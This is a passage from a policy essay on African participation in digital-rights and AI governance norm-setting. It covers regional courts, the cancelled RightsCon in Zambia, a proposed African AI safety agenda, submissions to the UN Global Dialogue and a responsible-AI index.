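Worse, the local authority sometimes does the harm itself. CIPESA reports that at least 11 African governments have together spent more than $2 billion on smart-city surveillance, which they justified as a way to fight crime and terrorism. Nigeria, which defended its citizens' data against Meta, is the largest known spender, with over $470 million. A government like that could consult widely, write a surveillance law suited to its own institutions and enforce it efficiently, and its citizens would be less free as a result.

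Junck's essay contains a reply to the point about enforcement, which is that enforceability and power are "more than abstract governance topics" and are bound up with pressing local issues and people's experience. The country cases partly support this. Advice to enforce the law is poor unless the person giving it knows what is stopping enforcement, and the obstacles differ considerably. Nigerian drivers needed documents, the South African organisations needed a regulator whose authority the platforms would accept, and Kenyan protesters need to find out who is watching them. Bigger police budgets in all three countries would do some good, but perhaps also a lot of damage in Kenya.

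So her reply is a good argument for studying a place before trying to fix its institutions, but it supports her claim about who should set the norms less well. A foreign researcher could have discovered that Olatunji and John attached no exhibits, and the remedy would be the same whoever discovered it. Any auditor can also see a shortage of staff, and local knowledge does not solve it.

Junck has a partial answer to government surveillance. She wants the public to hold governments to account, which puts her on the side of the people being watched. But community groups can't easily restrain a government that is monitoring them, and may need an institution outside the country to do so.

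### Regional rules and local fit

A regional court can be such an institution. Global Voices' *The signal we cannot ignore* (2026) reports that the court of ECOWAS, the West African economic bloc, ruled against Senegal for shutting down the internet in 2023. The judges didn't have to defer to the government's view of what Senegal needed. Their distance from local politics was an advantage in this case, which suggests that decisions made locally aren't always better.

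Regional rules would also give governments more leverage over companies. Meta could threaten to leave Nigeria, a market of some 240 million people, and a small country would find such a threat harder to resist. If a whole bloc required platforms to answer its regulators, a company would have to leave the entire region to avoid the requirement. The three platforms that refused to answer questions in South Africa would have had a weaker excuse.

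A common regional text can repeat one mistake in many countries. A regional definition of labour could close the gap that Junck sees around platform work, but would spread that gap if it were badly drafted. Junck doesn't say which rules should be regional and which national. She reports that African Union efforts often stall because member states do too little and the organisations responsible lack resources, training and mandates.

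Regional rules aren't always locally grounded. *Futures of Digital Rights in SADC* (SAIIA, 2024) reports that Southern Africa's model law on data protection came out of a harmonisation project that the International Telecommunication Union and the European Commission supported. Companies also have an interest in harmonisation, since one set of rules is cheaper to follow than a dozen. According to the Global Center on AI Governance (GCG), one of the frameworks that Google commissioned from it covers cross-border cooperation on data protection. Common rules can benefit both companies and the public, but a company will probably care more about whether the rules match than whether they are strict.

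The cases suggest that countries could agree on the duties that companies owe everyone, such as giving a driver the reasons for a deactivation, hearing her appeal and answering a regulator's questions. Each country would then decide where she can complain, in which languages and who may represent her. It is harder to decide whether countries should settle employment status together or separately, because it depends on national labour law, and in South Africa the drivers lost because of a national definition.

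Workers have already tried drafting policy proposals at the regional level. In early 2024 Fairwork, a research project on platform work, brought worker and union representatives from six African countries to Nairobi for two days. They wrote a policy brief on five challenges, with recommendations to regional institutions and national agencies for each. Governments don't have to follow the brief, but it comes close to what Junck asks for, a regional proposal written by the people it is meant to protect.

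## African proposals for international AI governance and the dispute over universal standards

Junck wants Africans to help write norms that apply beyond their own borders, so she cares about the few occasions when governments and experts discuss such norms in Africa. RightsCon 2026 was supposed to be one of what she called the "rare moments" when the making of digital rights in Africa was the main focus.

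Access Now expected more than 2,600 people to attend its RightsCon conference in Lusaka, Zambia, and another 1,100 to join online. On 27 April, a day after a government press release endorsed the event, Zambia's technology ministry phoned to say that Chinese diplomats objected to the Taiwanese participants, according to Access Now's *A statement to our community* (2026). State media announced a "postponement" the next evening, a week before the opening. Access Now then heard informally that the conference could go ahead if it moderated certain topics and excluded communities at risk, including the Taiwanese, even from the online sessions, but it refused to do so.

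Semafor's *Zambia cancels tech and rights summit over Taiwan participation* (2026) also covers the cancellation, the local reports of Chinese pressure, and the technology minister's explanation that some speakers still needed administrative and security clearance.

China had plenty of influence over Zambia. Zambia owes it $5.7 billion, and a Chinese grant paid for the conference centre where RightsCon was due to meet, according to Just Security's *In Addition to Chinese Pressure, a Backsliding Democracy May Explain Zambia’s Decision*. But the Zambian government had its own reasons to avoid the attention RightsCon would bring, as it faced an election in August and was restricting opposition rallies and pressuring journalists. Li (2026), in *Why Zambia Cancelled RightsCon*, also considers both Chinese pressure and domestic politics.

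In its letter to Access Now, the ministry said it wanted "full alignment with Zambia's national values". This is awkward for anyone who argues for local norms, because an African government was using local values to decide what people could discuss. The Africa Editors Forum objected that such a test would make the state "the ultimate arbiter of acceptable speech". Junck would presumably side with the editors, but their objection depends on a standard that the Zambian government can't rewrite.

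In July, RightsCon (2026) announced a 24-hour online summit as a partial replacement. The summit can replace many of the talks, but local groups lose the chance to meet thousands of visitors in their own region.

### An African agenda for AI safety

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed international proposal that Junck has signed. She is one of 25 authors, seven of them from GCG, so the arguments belong to the whole group of authors. They use "AI safety" broadly to cover serious threats to people and the environment, and worry that powerful states' interest in technical dangers will push jobs and inequality off the agenda.

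The group sorts risks under three headings taken from the 2025 International AI Safety Report. One is malicious use, which includes fraud in Ghana, where scammers use deepfakes to imitate a victim's relatives and steal mobile money. It also includes misuse by governments. Activists in Zimbabwe and Uganda fear that governments will use facial recognition cameras for political surveillance, and the group notes that many African leaders have little record of tolerating opposition.

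Malfunction covers systems that fail because their makers designed them for use elsewhere. A credit-scoring model that ignores informal trade may reject people who could repay a loan, and a power cut can stop a diagnostic tool while it is in use.

Systemic risks come from AI's wider effects on society. Companies in rich countries have sent routine office work to Kenya and Ghana because labour there is cheaper. If AI can do that work more cheaply, the companies can move it back, and African countries lose the jobs and a route to economic growth. Discarded hardware adds to the electronic waste that informal recyclers handle, which often harms their health. Africa also hosts less than 1% of the world's supercomputers, which makes it hard for African researchers to run complex tests on the most advanced models, so they have to rely on tests that others designed.

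Few of these risks are unique to Africa. Call-centre workers in Manila face the same competition from AI, and people everywhere receive fraudulent calls. The group has better evidence that many Africans have less protection when something goes wrong. The group also argues that Africa differs from other poor regions because of its shared colonial history and its position between competing powers. This seems a good reason for African states to bargain together, but a weaker reason to give them different principles.

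The action plan has five points:

1. Governments should base AI rules on human rights, give priority to the people most exposed to economic harm, and involve affected communities in decisions.
2. An African AI Safety Institute should test locally developed models, study risks in the region and obtain enough computing power to evaluate frontier models from elsewhere.
3. Schools, free online courses and public campaigns should teach people about AI in many languages.
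4. An early warning system should detect deepfakes and coordinated disinformation, with test sets for more than 25 African languages.
5. The African Union should hold an annual forum on AI safety and security, with an initial mandate of at least ten years.

The forum may be the most useful of these, because the group wants it to use the leverage of 55 member states to negotiate with technology companies on behalf of African users.

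The early warning system is riskier. It would scan social media, messaging and radio, and help "authorities" and journalists act quickly against harmful content. A government that cancels a conference over national values could use the alerts to find its critics. The group acknowledges elsewhere in the paper that surveillance is a danger, and calls for legal safeguards in its first point, but it doesn't say who should be allowed to receive the alerts or who would decide that a message was harmful.

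The paper also does not estimate the plan's cost. It names companies and non-profits as funding sources, but relying on them would expose an African institute to the donor-driven agendas that Junck criticizes in her essay.

### Have African frameworks copied foreign ones?

The proposed forum builds on the African Union's 2024 Continental AI Strategy, which already calls for an annual conference on AI safety. The eleventh of the strategy's 15 areas for policy action concerns technical standards for safety and security. Under it, the African Union asks governments to develop flexible regulation and proposes an expert group on AI and peace, which it has since appointed. The strategy is soft law, so carrying out the rest depends on member states.

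Jake Effoduh, of Toronto Metropolitan University's law school, argued in 2026 that African frameworks, including this strategy, copy external models with little adaptation. The *African Agenda* arguably does the same, because its risk categories come from an international report and its safety institute resembles those that Britain, the United States and others set up after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park.

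The African Union's strategy does include a category of risk with no direct equivalent among the international report's three headings. This is risk to African values, such as the loss of indigenous knowledge when advanced models contain too little from African languages and cultures. It is one of four categories in the strategy, according to the African Observatory on Responsible AI, the GCG programme that used them in a submission to the United Nations. But an extra category doesn't change what a regulator does day to day, and Segun and colleagues themselves find that the strategy puts little emphasis on technical measures such as detecting misinformation.

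It would be fairer to judge a borrowed institution by its work. A safety institute that tests models in Oromo or Kiswahili could find failures that an English test would miss, even if it copied its structure from the UK. Effoduh's criticism matters most where a government has copied the text of a foreign rule without asking who will apply it or what local problem it should solve.

### What GCG asked the United Nations for

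In 2026 the Observatory sent its submission to the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance. More than 40 people, including Junck, Effoduh and staff from Meta and Google, attended the consultation that informed it. The text is therefore an institutional position, and Junck and Effoduh may not agree with all of it. The list of attendees includes academics, officials, campaigners and start-ups but no trade union, although the submission names data labellers and content moderators among the workers left out of global discussions.

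The Observatory asks for red lines, limits that no government or company may cross, "ideally through a global convention on AI and human and peoples' rights". The phrase "peoples' rights" comes from the African Charter of 1981, which gives rights to whole peoples as well as to individuals, including rights to development and over their natural resources. Collective rights could matter for AI because a person can refuse to hand over her own data but cannot easily claim a share of the value that companies gain from a language or a region's minerals. The Observatory wants Africans to receive a fair share of the value that their data, knowledge and resources help create. A convention that recognised such collective claims would be a good example of norm-setting in Junck's sense, because Africans would be adding to a shared list of rights instead of asking for an exemption from it.

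The Observatory does not name any particular use of AI that the convention should ban. Almost any government can support red lines in general, but the African governments that have spent heavily on smart-city surveillance would find it harder to accept a ban on mass facial recognition.

The Observatory also asks for a global fund for computing power in the Global South, especially in fragile states. This would help African researchers test advanced models, which they can't now do themselves. But more computing requires more data centres, and in the same submission the Observatory criticises AI's use of energy, water and land. It hopes the fund would reduce environmental harm from unchecked expansion, but doesn't explain how the fund would weigh a laboratory's need for chips against a clinic's need for water.

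### What the Dialogue did with these ideas

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It could not have adopted a convention, because it is a discussion forum that cannot produce binding results. Its co-chairs write a summary that governments don't negotiate, which reduces the summary's political weight, according to Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*.

eTrade for all reports that panellists called for concrete obligations and red lines to protect human rights. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* says civil society groups went further and asked the co-chairs to include prohibitions on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring and lethal uses of AI, among other things.

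The UN has published four areas of emerging agreement identified by the co-chairs. One is that human rights, and the protection of children in particular, deserve attention throughout the life of an AI system. Another is that poorer countries need sustained investment in computing power, data and skills. None of the four includes red lines, a convention or a fund. The Observatory came closer to getting what it wanted on computing power. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, proposed a Global Fund for AI to help developing countries build infrastructure and expertise, according to the commercial site Enterprise DNA. Governments would still have to pay for the fund.

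Delegations also agreed less on human rights than the co-chairs' wording suggests. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) compares the statements they submitted. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in international human rights law. The statement of the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries that includes most African states, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Japan's and Türkiye's statements did not mention human rights either. Access to technology was the recurring theme and, according to the post, the one on which the Dialogue could produce commitments. One of the post's three writers, Yohannes Ayalew, had attended the Observatory's consultation, so this is partly the view of someone involved in the African proposals.

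Junck hopes that African participation will bring neglected harms into the discussion, but the bloc that speaks for many African governments asked mainly for technology. This is a serious difficulty for the argument that Africa should set norms, because African governments may not raise the concerns of African drivers or protesters when they join a meeting. We can't tell from the bloc's joint statement what Ghana or South Africa would have said alone, since statements on behalf of large groups tend to leave out whatever their members disagree about.

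Civil society in the same countries often wants something different. The Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance's *Joint statement* (2026) called for an approach to AI led by the Global South and based on human rights, so these groups, at least, think universal rights and Southern leadership belong together. They will have another chance to persuade governments when the Dialogue meets in New York in May 2027.

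### One yardstick for 138 countries

GCG already applies a common standard in its Global Index on Responsible AI, whose 2024 edition Junck wrote with six colleagues. The index covers 19 areas, such as "safety, accuracy and reliability". In each, researchers look for evidence of government frameworks such as laws and strategies, government actions, and work by non-state actors such as universities and campaign groups. The scores can be compared across countries and regions. Africa had the lowest average of any region for safety.

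Junck writes that 30 out of 40 African countries lack robust safeguards. The closest figure in Segun and colleagues is slightly different. They report that researchers assessed 41 African countries and found no evidence of AI safety activity in 30. In the other 11 (26.8%), the researchers found evidence of at least one kind of activity.

The index is a better measure of whether anyone has started work than of whether people are safer. A university project could be enough to put a country among the 11 with evidence of activity, even if its government had done nothing, so the number without robust safeguards may well have been higher than 30. Kenya was the only African country with all three kinds of evidence, but its government framework was a digital plan that called for a future AI strategy.

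The figures are also old. Researchers collected the data between November 2021 and November 2023, before the African Union published its strategy and before South Africa published its policy framework. The 2024 results are therefore best read as showing where countries stood three years ago. Junck said in June 2026 that a new edition was forthcoming.

A critic could ask how GCG can score Norway and Niger on one human rights scale while its head of research insists on considering local conditions. Such an index will miss some local protections. If village elders settle a dispute over the use of someone's photograph, for example, they probably leave no document for a researcher to find. A government that wants a better score can also publish a strategy more quickly than it can train inspectors.

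The best reply is that a common scale can measure whether people are protected without requiring every country to protect them in the same way. Segun and colleagues single out quite different kinds of work as progress on safety. Rwanda has a national AI policy, while Morocco's national human rights council published a report in which it asks developers to design systems around human rights. A common scale also lets citizens point out that their government protects people less well than a neighbouring one does. Without such a scale, a minister can answer, as Zambia's did, that the country has its own values.

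The index also reverses the usual direction of judgement, because GCG, a South African centre, decides what to measure and then scores the United States and European countries on it. This is a modest kind of norm-setting that doesn't depend on taking part in a summit. In the 2024 edition, most countries, not only African ones, lacked mechanisms to protect human rights from AI.

### The case for common standards

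The practical argument for international standards is that companies release the same model in many countries at once. Without them, 54 African regulators could each discover only after people have been harmed that a model gives dangerous medical advice or helps criminals write malicious software. A common duty to test models before release would also protect countries that have no laboratory of their own. Common rules would make it harder for a company to move to the country with the weakest regulator.

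The Observatory accepts much of this. It wants the UN to require minimum standards that are "globally acceptable and enforceable", and a global framework for redress because harms from AI cross borders. But it also asks the Dialogue to avoid detailed, prescriptive rules, and complains that existing global frameworks are written as if every region had the same problems. These requests can be compatible. For instance, all countries might require a company to test its model for harmful medical advice, while Kenya decides which languages and illnesses the test must include.

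Agreeing on a minimum standard will be difficult. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) points out that governments and companies disagree about the risks, the necessary safeguards and who should set them. A standard that everyone can accept might be too weak to help anyone, while a strict one might reflect the priorities of the states with the most to offer in return for agreement. A lack of computing power makes this worse, because a country that depends on foreign companies for its AI cannot easily refuse their terms.

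Junck's view of what the rules should contain is fairly close to that of the defenders of common standards. She signed a plan whose first point is human rights and helped build an index that applies them everywhere. But she disagrees with many of those defenders about who should write the rules. In her essay, she doesn't call for a global convention, and she names the African Court and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights as bodies that already set the agenda.

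In one of its smaller requests, the Observatory asks the Dialogue to track and publish whose input shaped its final decisions, which would help to show whether African participation has any effect. If the organisers did this in New York, an African drivers' union could see whether its proposal had changed the text.
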